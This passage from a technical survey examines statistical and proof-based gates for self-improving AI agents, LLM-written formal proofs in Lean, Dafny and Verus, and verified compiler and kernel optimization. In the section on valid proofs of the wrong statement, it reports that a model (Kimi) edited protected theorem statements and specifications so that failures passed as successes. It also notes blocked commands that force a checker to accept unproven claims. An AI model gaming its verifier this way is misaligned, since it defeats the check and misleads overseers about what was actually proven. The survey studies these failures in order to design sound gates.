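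SGM's extra caution had very little benefit here. Almost all the false acceptances it avoided were changes that made no difference, and the separate tests accepted harmful changes in at most one run out of 2,000. The losses were partly due to the particular betting test used, which is weak for gains as small as 0.10. At the tenth attempt, it accepts such a gain only 4.6% of the time. But Wu and colleagues calculate that even the best possible test with 512 observations would accept it only 14.6% of the time.

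### How much evidence a small gain needs

A formula in the same paper gives a number of observations that is enough for one standard test. If the true improvement is $\mu$ and we accept a probability $\beta$ of missing it, the test needs

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\log(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

paired observations, each of which compares the candidate and the current system on the same task. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the logarithms are natural.

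On the tenth attempt, with a total error budget of 0.05 split as before and a 10% chance of missing a real gain, $\alpha_{10} = 0.05/110$. Then $2\left(\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha_{10})} + \sqrt{\log(10)}\right)^2$ is about 36.84. Dividing by the square of the improvement gives about 3,700 pairs for an improvement of 0.10 and about 92,000 for an improvement of 0.02.

| Attempt | Pairs for a gain of 0.10 | Pairs for a gain of 0.02 |
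|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2,400 | 59,000 |
| 10 | 3,700 | 92,000 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 126,000 |

The evidence needed depends far more on the size of the gain than on the number of attempts. A gain one fifth as large needs 25 times as much evidence, while the hundredth attempt needs only about twice as much as the first. The formula is conservative, though. If every observation is either a win or a loss, a test designed for that case needs about 2,100 pairs instead of 3,700.

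Whether such numbers are a burden depends on how long one observation takes. Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier and used their gate to test two changes to it, with 25,000 pairs each time. The comparisons took about half a minute per attempt, while all the training took roughly four hours. The gate accepted the first change, which raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but the gate detected no improvement and rejected it. That candidate was only 0.04 points better on a separate set of images, so rejecting it sacrificed almost no accuracy.

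Coding agents are much slower to test. If each task takes ten minutes, 3,700 pairs need about 1,200 hours of running time and 92,000 pairs need about three and a half years, although many machines could share the work. Certifying a training method is harder still because each observation requires a complete training run. In one case with 25 pairs of runs, the average gain was 2.35 percentage points, but a lower bound was −79.66 points. The revised paper doesn't count this as a certified improvement.

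Wu and colleagues prove that a gate of this kind will accept only finitely many changes in an endless run if there is a fixed limit on the number of fresh win-or-loss observations each attempt can use. It therefore can't meet the condition from *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that the acceptance rates for safe changes must add up to infinity. The theorem's bound for 512 observations is astronomically large, so it gives no useful estimate of when the acceptances stop. Allowing more observations at later attempts can avoid this result, and the table suggests that the number needn't grow quickly.

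### A gate that accepted nothing

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built a similar gate into SEA, a larger system for coding agents. SEA keeps the underlying language model frozen but changes the harness and the strategy instructions that the model receives. It can also search for better solutions to each task.

Sengupta stresses that such gates can only select among behaviours the frozen model already produces. If the model solves a task in 10% of its attempts and a reliable check recognises the solution, the chance of finding a solution in ten independent attempts is about 65%. If the model makes the same mistake every time, more attempts don't help. In the experiments, GPT-5.5 worked on 52 SWE-bench tasks under many configurations. It solved the same 17 tasks under every configuration and never solved 10 others.

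GPT-5.5 solved 29 tasks with SEA's algorithms switched off but the surrounding software in place, and 34 with the algorithms on. Another model, GLM 5.2, solved 24 with them off and 28 with them on. But the full system left out the statistical gate, because a round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for everything else together. The gains are therefore evidence for the search and the strategy instructions, but not evidence for or against the gate.

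When Sengupta ran the gate alone, it accepted no edits, so the agent kept the same configuration as in the 29-task run, but it solved 36 tasks. That difference of seven was due to chance, and it is larger than the gain of five that Sengupta credits to the full system. Each result comes from a single run. Even if the full system had solved the same 29 tasks plus five more, the exact test that Wu and colleagues used for their image classifier would give a p-value of 1/32 (about 0.031), slightly too high to pass at the first attempt, where the limit is 0.025.

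SEA has a sensible way to reduce the drawback of this caution. The gate decides which harness the agent keeps for future tasks, but the system saves the best solution to the current task even if the harness that produced it fails the test.

A simpler gate in SEA shows why it is useful to test plausible repairs. Many of the model's edits failed to apply to the code. The proposed repair removed markers that the model appeared to have copied from a list of changes, but it fixed none of the 34 failed edits on which the system tried it, so the gate rejected it. Most of the edits had failed because they referred to code that an earlier patch had already replaced.

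### Improvements the gate could not certify

When a gate accepts nothing, there may have been no good proposals, or there may have been too little evidence to identify them. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), cited elsewhere as Safe Harness, provides a way to tell these cases apart.

The designers define the generator's reachability as the probability that one run produces a good enough change. If this is 2% and the generator makes 20 independent proposals, the chance that at least one is good enough is about 33%. No gate can find a good enough change more often than that, however well it tests the proposals. To estimate reachability, the designers thoroughly test a sample of proposals, including some that the gate rejected, on separate tasks.

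Cai and colleagues tried this on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. A fixed language model made 288 attempts to modify its harness, using three methods. The gate evaluated the results on 48 tasks, and the researchers then tested them on 56 others, running each task three times. About 95 attempts met the target in the second test (between 26% and 39%, depending on the method), while the gate had accepted two attempts.

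The gate did not necessarily reject 93 real improvements. The estimates are noisy, with intervals as wide as 13% to 65% for one method. The target was also loose. It required a gain of at least 0.05 from tasks the old agent had failed but allowed performance on the other tasks to change by up to 0.50 on average, so a modification could meet the target and still make the agent worse overall.

The evidence is firmer for one rejected change. Repeated tests supported an overall gain of at least 0.056 on the 56 tasks. In the original test, its estimated gain on failed tasks was 0.146, above the required 0.05. But with so few tasks, the lower bound was only 0.038, so the gate rejected it. More evidence might have reversed that decision, even with the same suggester.

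The gate's rule can also block good candidates. Suppose an agent solves 96% of its tasks and the rule allows an average change of up to 0.05 on them. To be safe, the rule counts this whole change as a loss, which comes to 0.048 overall. Fixing every failed task would gain only 0.04, so the gate has to reject every candidate, even one that fixes half the failures and breaks nothing. Cai and colleagues remove this limit with a second rule, which measures how much each candidate loses on the tasks the agent already solves. As the agent nears a perfect score, however, the remaining gains become so small that any valid gate may need more and more evidence.

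### What carries over to formal proof

Designers of a suggester-verifier agent could distinguish failures to generate good ideas from failures to prove them by simulating a sample of the unproven ideas suggested when the agent falls back. If many of these ideas look good, the agent is losing value because it lacks proofs, but if few do, a better theorem prover won't help much. This test would estimate the loss, which the fallback rate can't do, but only as accurately as the simulation allows.

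Proofs can have a ceiling similar to the one in Cai and colleagues' first rule. Steinhardt's simplified model can lead to a good change being rejected because it allows for moves that the real system can't make. Sengupta's point about selection also holds, because a verifier can't approve an action that its suggester never proposes.

Statistical gates mainly miss small improvements, because large ones stand out quickly in tests. This pattern doesn't carry over to proof gates, because a proof of a small gain needn't be longer than a proof of a large one. It may take a few lines to prove that removing a redundant step saves a thousandth of a second, while a change that doubles an agent's score may have no proof at all. So the 2% that SGM kept in the artificial experiment can't be used to estimate what a proof gate would keep. In the earlier example with a million candidates, an agent lost over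 half of the possible gain because it had no proofs for the top 1%. A statistical gate with a reasonable amount of evidence is unlikely to fail in that way, as long as its tests cover what makes those candidates valuable.

Proofs in a sound theory don't use up an error budget, so the thousandth proof is as safe as the first. But this advantage disappears if the axioms come from statistical tests. Suppose an agent adds a new 95% confidence interval to its axioms before each of 40 decisions. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 intervals are correct is about 13%. A proof-restricted agent that learns about the world this way therefore needs an error budget too.

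Tests are weakest where a single failure would be a disaster. Wu and colleagues mention earlier work on medical software which found that repeatedly accepting versions "about as good" as the last can add up to a serious decline. Requiring strict improvement prevents this for average scores, but a rare catastrophe barely affects an average. Fallenstein wanted a risk below one in 100 billion for each rewrite of an AI's goals. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300 billion trials without a failure for every rewrite. A proof needs no trials because it covers every case in the formal model.

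## Experiments on programs that must carry proofs

Computer programs are convenient for measuring how much a proof requirement holds an agent back, because researchers can check separately whether a program works and whether a model can prove that it works. In 2025, language models usually wrote code that passed its tests but seldom proved it correct in Lean, the proof language used in most of these experiments. By 2026, the best systems could prove most of the same small programs correct, but they still failed on long proofs about large programs.

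In these experiments, the theorem to be proved states that a program meets its specification, a formal description of what the program must output for every permitted input. In Lean, the author supplies the steps of the proof and a small trusted program checks them. In Dafny and Verus (which verifies programs in Rust), the author mostly writes hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop, and an automatic solver tries to fill in the rest of the proof.

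### The first scores

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) tests language models on 189 small programming tasks in Lean. A typical task is to remove the element at a given position from a list, and half of the reference programs have nine lines or fewer. OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten general-purpose models, wrote code that passed the tests in 72.6% of tasks. When the researchers gave it a program from the benchmark and a specification, it proved that the program met the specification in only 4.9% of cases. Since o3 didn't write these programs, its coding mistakes can't explain the failures.

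A model trained to write proofs reached 11.2% in one attempt. Letting models correct their proofs up to 64 times with Lean's error messages raised the best rate to 20.1%. In the hardest version of the test, where the model had to write the specification, the program and the proof, o3 got the specification and program right in 41.2% of tasks but also produced a valid proof in only 3.2%. The proof requirement therefore excluded about twelve of every thirteen tasks in which o3 got the specification and program right.

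*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapted 161 Python exercises to Lean and gave each system ten minutes per problem. The system first had to write a specification and prove it equivalent to a reference specification written by people. It then had to write a program and prove that it met the reference. Claude 3.7, working with a proof-search agent called COPRA, wrote code that compiled and passed the example tests for 65.2% of problems and proved 8.7% of the programs correct, the highest rate in the study. The only problem on which any system completed both steps was adding two integers.

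*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Models wrote the program and the proof together, usually with five attempts, and could change the program to make the proof easier. The benchmark does not score unproven code separately, but Bursuc and colleagues observed that models wrote programs easily and struggled with the proofs.

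| Test | Language | Tasks | Working code | Accepted proof | Model |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| VERINA | Lean | 189 | 72.6% | 4.9%, for supplied programs | o3 |
| CLEVER | Lean | 161 | 65.2% | 8.7% | Claude 3.7 with COPRA |
| Vericoding | Dafny | 2,334 | Not reported | 67.5% | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Vericoding | Verus | 2,166 | Not reported | 30.9% | GPT-5 |
| Vericoding | Lean | 2,361 | Not reported | 17.9% | GPT-5 |

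The success rates rise to 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean if a vericoding task counts as solved when any of the nine models solved it. The gap between languages remains when the tasks are almost the same. Bursuc and colleagues translated VERINA's tasks from Lean into Dafny and Verus, and by the same measure the models solved 87.3% of them in Dafny, 46.8% in Verus and 25.4% in Lean. Imperfect translations may explain some of this gap. They think the low Lean scores are mostly due to training, since the models' training data contained far more Lean written for mathematics than for programs.

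### How far the gap had closed by 2026

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the CLEVER test with three agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. These agents could run Lean as they worked and search its library for useful theorems. In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues gave several provers VERINA's finished programs and specifications. The best prover, Numina-Lean-Agent, proved 159 of the 183 entries that had no known errors. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports results on the vericoding tasks for GPT-5.4 with a limit of 50 model calls.

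| Test, all in Lean | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| VERINA, proofs about supplied programs | 4.9% | 86.9% |
| CLEVER, program and proof | 14 of 161 | 105 of 161 |
| CLEVER, whole task | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 |
| Vericoding, tasks from VERINA | 14.3% | 96.3% |
| Vericoding, tasks from VerifiedCogen | 34.9% | 96.5% |
| Vericoding, arithmetic on large numbers | 12.9% | 87.1% |

The first row gives one attempt by o3 in 2025, and the last three rows compare GPT-5 with GPT-5.4. Better models are only part of the explanation, because the newer systems also had more attempts and better tools. On CLEVER, the Claude and GPT-5.4 agents had up to an hour for each step instead of ten minutes for the whole problem. All three models came out after CLEVER was public, but complete correctness proofs were available for only four of its problems, so the agents could not have memorised many proofs.

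Other work suggests that the way an agent searches makes a large difference. In *P³* (2026), planning the program and its proof together raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate on VERINA to 72.0%, from 59.3% for an agent with the same Lean tools but no special strategy. *VeriBase* (2026) reports a similar gain from a library of general theorems about programs, which raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate on VERINA tasks from 66.7% to 80.2%. A suggester could use both methods without any change to the verifier.

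All these tests score a program as correct or incorrect, so a slow program that is easy to prove counts as much as a fast one. High scores therefore show that models can find some provable program for most small tasks, but not that this program is as good as the best one the model could have written without a proof.

### Wrong code, wrong specifications and failed searches

A proof may be missing because the program is wrong rather than because the search failed, and in that case the gate should reject the program. For this reason, *Vero* (2026), a test in which agents build whole software repositories, counts only fully proven repositories as solved.

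Sosso and colleagues separated the causes by asking their agents to report when a task was impossible and to support the claim with an argument or a counterexample. Claude tried to write and prove a program for each of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications:

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---:|
| Valid proof | 104 |
| Reported as impossible, blaming the specification | 42 |
| Reported as impossible for another reason | 6 |
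| No proof found, or out of time | 9 |

Most of the missing proofs were due to faulty specifications. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 references, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Of the 78 problems with a sound reference and no other defect, GPT-5.4 proved 72 (92.3%) and Claude proved 70. The original 2025 scores somewhat understated the models' ability, although faulty specifications can't account for a score as low as 8.7%.

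Claude's programs were seldom at fault. In three runs over the whole set, Claude found seven errors in its own programs, on five problems. Three came from programs that stop after a fixed number of steps, such as 200 rounds of Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses zero. Such a program may pass every test and still fail on a large enough input. Rejecting it is correct under the specification, but may still discard a useful program if no one needs inputs that large.

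Two of the problems depend on open questions in mathematics. One uses the Collatz sequence, in which each even number is halved and each odd number $n$ becomes $3n+1$. A proof that the program always finishes would essentially prove the Collatz conjecture, that the sequence always reaches 1. The other asks for the $n$th prime Fibonacci number, and nobody knows whether there are infinitely many. Both programs are easy to write and work on ordinary inputs, but a proof gate would reject them. Unlike the artificial unprovable candidates in the earlier theorems, these two come from a set of ordinary programming exercises, though they make up only about 1% of it.

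### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Of Claude's 104 valid proofs, 34 were about faulty specifications. These proofs are sound, but they don't establish that the program does what people wanted. Such proofs were more common when the error made the specification weaker. Over half of the faulty references contained simple slips in Lean, such as missing parentheses or an "and" where the author meant "if ... then".

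A specification can be so weak that a useless program satisfies it. Thakur and colleagues give an example from FVAPPS, an older set of tasks whose specifications a language model wrote. The program should calculate the smallest number of coins needed to win every vote in an election, where some voters want money and others will follow if enough people vote the same way. The specification requires only that the answer is never negative, never exceeds a certain total, and is zero in some simple cases. A program that always outputs 0 meets these conditions, and the proof takes a few short lines.

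Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original. Testing can catch some of these errors. The system in *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) also runs each verified component on the examples in the problem description before releasing it.

If a specification is too strict, the gate instead rejects good programs. A suggester-verifier agent faces the same two errors if its utility model overrates or underrates an action. In CLEVER, these errors affected half of the references, although people had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and 15 minutes reviewing it.

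The verifier must also make sure that the suggester proves the original statement, since even a strong proof checker is of little use if the suggester can choose what it checks. In early runs by Sosso and colleagues, Kimi often edited parts of the file that it was supposed to leave alone, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem or rewriting the specification. Some of these edits made failures look like successes, until the researchers added a program that restored the original text. Bursuc and colleagues also had to block commands that make the checker accept a claim without proof.

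### What a proof costs

The successful proofs in the first CLEVER experiments were short. Claude 3.7 with COPRA produced 14 correctness proofs, which averaged 14 lines and had at most 35. It took an average of 166 seconds to find each one. Proofs that people wrote for a small sample of the problems ranged from 10 to 225 lines.

In 2026, the Claude agent took a median of 83 seconds and $0.25 to write a specification or a program, and a median of 6.7 minutes and $1.17 to attempt a proof about one. The proof figures include attempts to prove that two specifications are equivalent. Asking for a proof therefore made each task several times more expensive, but the amounts are small for any important decision.

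Failed searches use much more computation than successful ones. Kimi's successful attempts used between 0.3 and 1.9 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), depending on the task. Its failures on the harder tasks ran to the four-hour limit and used 17 to 20 million. Claude's attempts that reached their one-hour limit cost about $11 each. So a proof-restricted agent will tend to use the most computation on decisions where it ends up with the fallback.

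Better search can greatly reduce the cost. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes an agent that solved all 100 software-verification tasks with Claude Opus 5 for $111, or about $1 per solved task. Numina-Lean-Agent, using a different model, solved 86 of the same tasks for $2,011, or about $23 per solved task. Under a stricter rule about which axioms a proof may use, the cheaper agent's score falls from 100 to 96.

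### Longer programs and longer proofs

On some harder tests, models are still much better at writing code than at writing proofs. VeriContest consists of 946 competitive-programming problems in Rust. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest proof score in the original experiments, at 13.95%, although it wrote correct code for 92.18% of the problems. The 50 longest reference proofs each add between 527 and 1,777 lines to the program.

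*SeVerus* (2026) measures how much of a long proof an agent can rebuild. It starts with verified Rust projects whose main theorems depend on many smaller results, called lemmas. The researchers remove the lemmas a few at a time, and the agent has to prove the main theorem along with everything that is missing. A complete proof exists in every case, so when the agent fails, it is because its search did not find one.

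On three small projects, the agents using GPT-6 Sol and Luna rebuilt the whole proof. On a larger one, they could replace about 160 of 180 lemmas. On another, Sol could replace 47 of 153 lemmas and Luna 42. On the largest project, which has 655 lemmas, the agents succeeded only when almost the entire proof was already in place.

Each proof has a series of levels, with more lemmas removed at each one. Sol completely rebuilt 52 of 60 proofs (87%) but reliably solved only 35% of all the levels. Almost all the unsolved levels belong to a few long proofs in the three largest projects. An agent could therefore have a low fallback rate on everyday decisions and still fail to prove most of its ambitious plans.

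Human engineers had found all these proofs, so the limit is in the agents' search, and it may rise as quickly as it did on the smaller tests. This resembles the earlier example with four actions, where B had a proof that was too long to find.

### The attempt to build the agent in Botworld

In their Botworld project, described earlier, Kumar and Fallenstein aimed to implement the suggester-verifier design itself in a theorem prover for higher-order logic (HOL), but they didn't get as far as measuring how often the agent would use its fallback.

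Soares discussed the project, then still under way, in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had asked outside experts to review MIRI's work. One reviewer pointed out that the researchers had formalised a proof system but apparently had no working proof checker inside the logic, and had not yet tried the method on a program that updates itself. The reviewer warned that the method could fail at scale in ways hard to predict.

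Soares agreed with this overview. He reported that progress had been slow because the project kept running into practical problems that required changes to HOL. The purpose was to test the theory and to encourage other researchers to develop verification tools for systems that change over time. He also wrote that MIRI did not intend to build practical AI systems out of theorem provers.

Kumar and Fallenstein estimated that a self-improving agent would take four person-years to build, but language models could not yet do much of this work. Current models might shorten that time considerably, though the agent would depend on a large body of existing proofs, and these models do worst on large verified projects.

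### An interpreter that must prove its changes

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a small working interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rule for applying functions to values. A person, a language model or a search program may propose a new version of the rule. The interpreter adopts it only with a Lean proof that the change is a conservative extension, meaning that it can add new behaviour but must preserve existing behaviour.

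The gate accepts a change that lets a number be used as a function. In the interpreter's notation, `(+ 1 2)` applies addition to 1 and 2 and gives 3. The original rules give no meaning to `(2 3 4)`, which has a number in the function's place. After the change, the interpreter multiplies the numbers and returns 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3.

The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The change would make `(+ 1 2)` give 6 instead of 3, so it isn't a conservative extension and no valid proof exists. The interpreter then keeps its current rule as the fallback.

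The standard of proof here is much easier to state than "at least as much expected utility", because it needs no model of the outside world. But it also excludes some useful changes. If the original interpreter had an arithmetic error, correcting it would change an existing result, so the gate would have to reject the correction.

The interpreter has several levels, each running the one below, and the rules of each gate can be changed through the gate one level up. The designers could in principle relax a standard that proved too strict, if the change passed the higher gate. Amin's two examples show that the mechanism works, but they are no guide to how many useful changes it would reject.

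## Compilers and cryptographic code accepted only with a proof

Program optimization is the closest working example of the suggester-verifier design. An untrusted search proposes a faster version of a program, and a checker accepts it only with a proof that it computes the same results. Otherwise, the system keeps the original program. The best of these systems lose little or no speed by requiring proofs. Others lose a lot, usually because their checker can't verify some of the faster programs the search finds.

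### Checking each rewrite separately

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, rewriting the program to make it faster. Developers can prove in advance that the compiler will translate every program correctly, but this takes a lot of work. In 1998, Pnueli and colleagues described an alternative called translation validation, which checks each translation after it is produced, without having to trust the compiler.

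The optimizer can then use any method, including random search or a language model. Errors it would make on other programs don't matter, because the check covers only the current rewrite.

The drawback is that a rewrite can fail the check. Yang, Shirako and Sarkar (2024), in *Fully Verified Instruction Scheduling*, object that such a compiler works only when its untrusted part happens to produce a correct result. But if the compiler keeps the original code whenever a check fails, the program only misses a possible speedup.

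### CryptOpt

*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to the arithmetic behind elliptic-curve cryptography, which web browsers use to secure connections. The functions multiply or square numbers modulo a large prime. Programmers often write them by hand in assembly language, because ordinary compilers mainly optimize loops and branches, and this code has few of either.

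CryptOpt starts with a random correct version of a function. It then moves an operation or swaps an instruction for an equivalent one, times both versions on the actual processor, and keeps the change unless it makes the code slower. Each run tries 200,000 changes.

The checker runs the original and final code on symbols instead of numbers, which gives a formula for each output. It puts the formulas into a standard form, for example by sorting the terms of a sum, so that $(a+b)+c$ and $(b+c)+a$ become identical. If the formulas match for every output, it accepts the new code. A machine-checked proof in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, establishes that programs with matching formulas are equivalent.

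Without the rule needed to match two formulas, the checker would reject a correct program. But Kuepper and colleagues designed the search and the checker together, so that the checker can handle every kind of change the search makes. They expected every check to pass in normal use.

They tested multiplication and squaring for nine primes on ten Intel and AMD processors. On average, CryptOpt's code ran 1.74 times as fast as code from GCC and 1.40 times as fast as code from Clang, the two standard open-source compilers. The table shows some of the multiplication results.

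| Prime used in | Speed relative to GCC | Speed relative to Clang |
|---|---:|---:|
| secp256k1 (Bitcoin) | 2.62 | 1.80 |
| P-256 | 2.61 | 1.70 |
| Curve25519 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Curve448 | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| P-521 | 0.97 | 1.30 |

The weak results for the last two primes seem to come from the search, not the proof requirement. Their functions have over 500 instructions, and Kuepper and colleagues suspect that a single small change affects the running time too little to guide the search.

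Hand-written assembly is a harder test for CryptOpt. In a benchmark of complete operations on Curve25519, CryptOpt's arithmetic cut one OpenSSL implementation's time from 530,000 to 524,000 processor cycles but raised another's from 455,000 to 461,000. The fastest implementation took 452,000 cycles, about 2% less than CryptOpt's best, and came from Project Everest, which also produces verified code. On the three newest Intel processors, CryptOpt's versions were the fastest. Kuepper and colleagues expected hand-written code to catch up once programmers adapted it to the new chips.

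The proofs also take little time to check, about 11 minutes in total for one version of each of the 18 functions, compared with 20 to 40 hours for the whole process. CryptOpt can rank its candidates by speed without proving anything, so it needs to check only the final version.

CryptOpt never tries a different algorithm, because its search makes only changes that preserve the program's meaning. An older tool, STOKE, makes arbitrary changes and can find new algorithms for very short programs. On these much longer functions, it mostly timed out or produced broken code, and its one usable result was 73% slower than CryptOpt's. Restricting the search to changes that are easy to verify helped here because it left far fewer programs to search through.

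The proof covers what the code calculates, but not whether its running time reveals a secret key. To prevent such leaks, Kuepper and colleagues rely on the search being able to make only certain kinds of change, so they still partly trust the search.

### CompCert and Chamois-CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program does. According to its manual, this code reaches about 90% of the performance of code from GCC 11 at optimization level 1 on 64-bit ARM processors. GCC optimizes more aggressively at levels 2 and 3, so CompCert trails the best unverified compilers by more than 10%.

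*Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021) reports that the moderate speed of code compiled with CompCert puts off developers of less critical software. Aviation developers, however, often switch off almost all compiler optimizations to make certification easier, so a verified compiler can give them faster code than they would otherwise have.

*The Chamois CompCert Compiler* describes an extended version of CompCert, developed at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, that uses translation validation to narrow the gap. One of its main additions is instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions so that the processor spends less time waiting. This matters most on processors that execute instructions strictly in order. In *Formally Verified Superblock Scheduling* (2022), untrusted programs propose the new order, and verified checkers confirm that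 the code's meaning is unchanged, even when instructions move across a branch. Gourdin (2021), in *Formally Verified Postpass Scheduling with Peephole Optimization for AArch64*, used the same approach on ARM processors to merge pairs of instructions that load data from memory.

On a processor made by Kalray, scheduled programs ran about 40% faster on average than unscheduled ones. They usually ran faster than code compiled by GCC at optimization level 1, but not yet faster than code compiled at levels 2 and 3.

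Each new kind of optimization in CompCert needs its own verified checker or its own proof, and for years nobody had written these for some optimizations that GCC performs even at level 1. CompCert's remaining gap therefore doesn't mean that its checkers reject many good rewrites. A suggester that supplies a complete proof with each rewrite would make this work unnecessary, because one general proof checker can handle any kind of rewrite.

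### Vectorized loops that nobody could verify

Requiring proofs had a more visible drawback in *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024), in which Taneja, Laird and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite 149 small loops so that each instruction processes eight numbers at once. Compilers often leave such loops unchanged because they can't rule out that one step depends on the result of another.

Taneja and colleagues generated up to 100 versions of each loop and ran them on random inputs. For 125 loops, at least one version gave the same output as the original. They then used Alive2, which turns the question of whether two pieces of code are equivalent into a logic problem for an automatic solver.

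| Outcome | Loops |
|---|---:|
| No version passed the tests | 24 |
| Passed the tests, but Alive2 found an error | 37 |
| Passed the tests, and Alive2 proved it equivalent | 57 |
| Passed the tests, but Alive2 could not decide | 31 |

The 37 errors show why tests alone were not enough. In one case, the original loop read from an array only under a certain condition, while GPT-4's version always read eight elements from it. This can cause undefined behaviour, meaning the language sets no limits on what the program does, and the problem may not show up in every run.

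The gate may have rejected correct code among the other 31 rewrites. Alive2 couldn't decide these because the solver ran out of time or memory, or because Alive2 had no definition for some of the vector instructions. If all 31 were correct, the gate rejected 35% of the correct rewrites that had passed the tests. If they were correct as often as the ones Alive2 could decide, it rejected about 25%.

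Better proof methods had already reduced this loss considerably. Alive2 proved only 26 rewrites on its own and left 82 undecided. Taneja and colleagues then simplified the problems, mainly by writing out the repeated steps of each loop before passing it to Alive2. This raised the number of proofs to 57 for the same set of rewrites.

These proofs are only partial, however. They cover a single pass through the vectorized loop, which does the work of several passes through the original. They also assume that the number of steps divides evenly into such passes and that the arrays don't overlap in memory. A gate that required full proofs might have accepted fewer rewrites.

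Taneja and colleagues timed only the 57 rewrites with proofs. Many were faster than the compilers' own code, by up to 9.4 times, although some were slower. Because the undecided rewrites weren't timed, we can't tell whether they were more valuable. They might have been, since GPT-4 tended to gain the most on loops with complicated dependences between steps, and one of the methods for simplifying proofs works only on loops with no dependences between steps. But that method settled just five loops, so this is weak evidence.

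*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) describes Trivet, which addresses some of Alive2's limits by having language models write Lean proofs. These proofs can cover any number of passes through a loop. In the paper's test set, Alive2 validated 20 of the 30 loop-free rewrites that used fixed-size numbers. It could not handle rewrites meant to work for numbers of any size.

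### Agents that write the faster code and the proof

*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the full design. Its agents receive a Lean function $f$ and must produce a faster function $f'$ with a proof that $f(x)=f'(x)$ for every input $x$.

The agents did this for 156 of the 189 small reference programs in the VERINA benchmark. Half of these rewrites were at most about 12% faster, but a few were much faster. One ran over 4,000 times as fast because it stored partial results in a table, where the original search repeated the same work many times. The proof had to connect the table's entries to the original search. So agents can sometimes find proofs even for large improvements.

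Ye and colleagues also translated 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean. The agents chose which functions to improve and produced 92 rewrites with proofs. The functions became 1.86 times as fast on average, but the applications only 1.12 times as fast, because speeding up a function that takes 20% of an application's running time can't cut that time by more than 20%. Of 51 usage scenarios, 47 improved. These speedups are relative to the Lean translations, and only 15 of the improved functions were faster than the ones in the original languages.

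These figures measure how much speed the agents gained with proofs, but not how much more they could have gained without them. Ye and colleagues note that an agent may fail to prove a fast, correct rewrite within its budget, and that a rewrite that is easy to prove may gain little speed.

Code that only has to pass tests gets some of its speed from errors, so comparison with it can overstate the loss. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found mistakes in 39.5% of the GPU programs that a test-based system had accepted. They also describe an apparent sixfold speedup in another system, which regenerated the test values instead of storing them.

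An agent that requires proofs can also use a shortcut that is valid only for some inputs. Suppose $g$ is a fast function that gives the right answer only when a list is already sorted. The agent can propose a new function that checks whether the list is sorted, runs $g$ if it is, and runs the original $f$ otherwise. This function is correct on every input, and the only extra work is the check. Designers of a suggester-verifier agent could similarly use a plan that is provably good only under conditions the agent can observe.

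### GPU code and rounding errors

Programs for graphics processors, called kernels, do most of the computation in modern AI systems, so companies have a strong incentive to make them faster. In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) present Volta, an equivalence checker for kernels optimized by people, compilers or language models. They show that Volta is sound and that it is also complete for a well-defined class of kernels, which includes many in practical use. Moser and colleagues' theorem that no gate can be sound, complete and always reach a decision concerns arbitrary programs, so it doesn't contradict this result.

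*LARK* (2026) instead has language models write Lean proofs that a kernel matches a reference program. An agent first divides the kernel into segments, because proving a large kernel equivalent all at once is too hard. LARK verified 10 of 12 simpler kernels with GLM 5.3 and all five harder ones with Claude Opus 5.5. It also verified nine of ten kernels taken at random from software in use. It correctly rejected the tenth, in which it found a data race, an error where the result can depend on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first.

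LARK's proofs assume exact arithmetic, but processors round their results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(10^{16}-10^{16})+1$ equals 1, while $10^{16}+(-10^{16}+1)$ equals 0, because the processor rounds the second bracket to $-10^{16}$. A rewrite that regroups a sum can therefore have a valid proof and still give a different answer. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) reports errors in model-written kernels that neither ordinary tests nor proofs about exact arithmetic detect.

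Demanding identical rounding would close this gap but exclude many useful rewrites whose results are close enough. To allow those rewrites, the designers would have to decide how much difference is acceptable and then prove that the difference stays within that limit, which is a harder proof.

### Amazon's authorization engine

Amazon Web Services uses an authorization engine to decide whether to allow a customer's request. Over 200 services call it, about a billion times a second in total. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues (2025) describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* how they replaced it with a verified version, which went into use in 2024.

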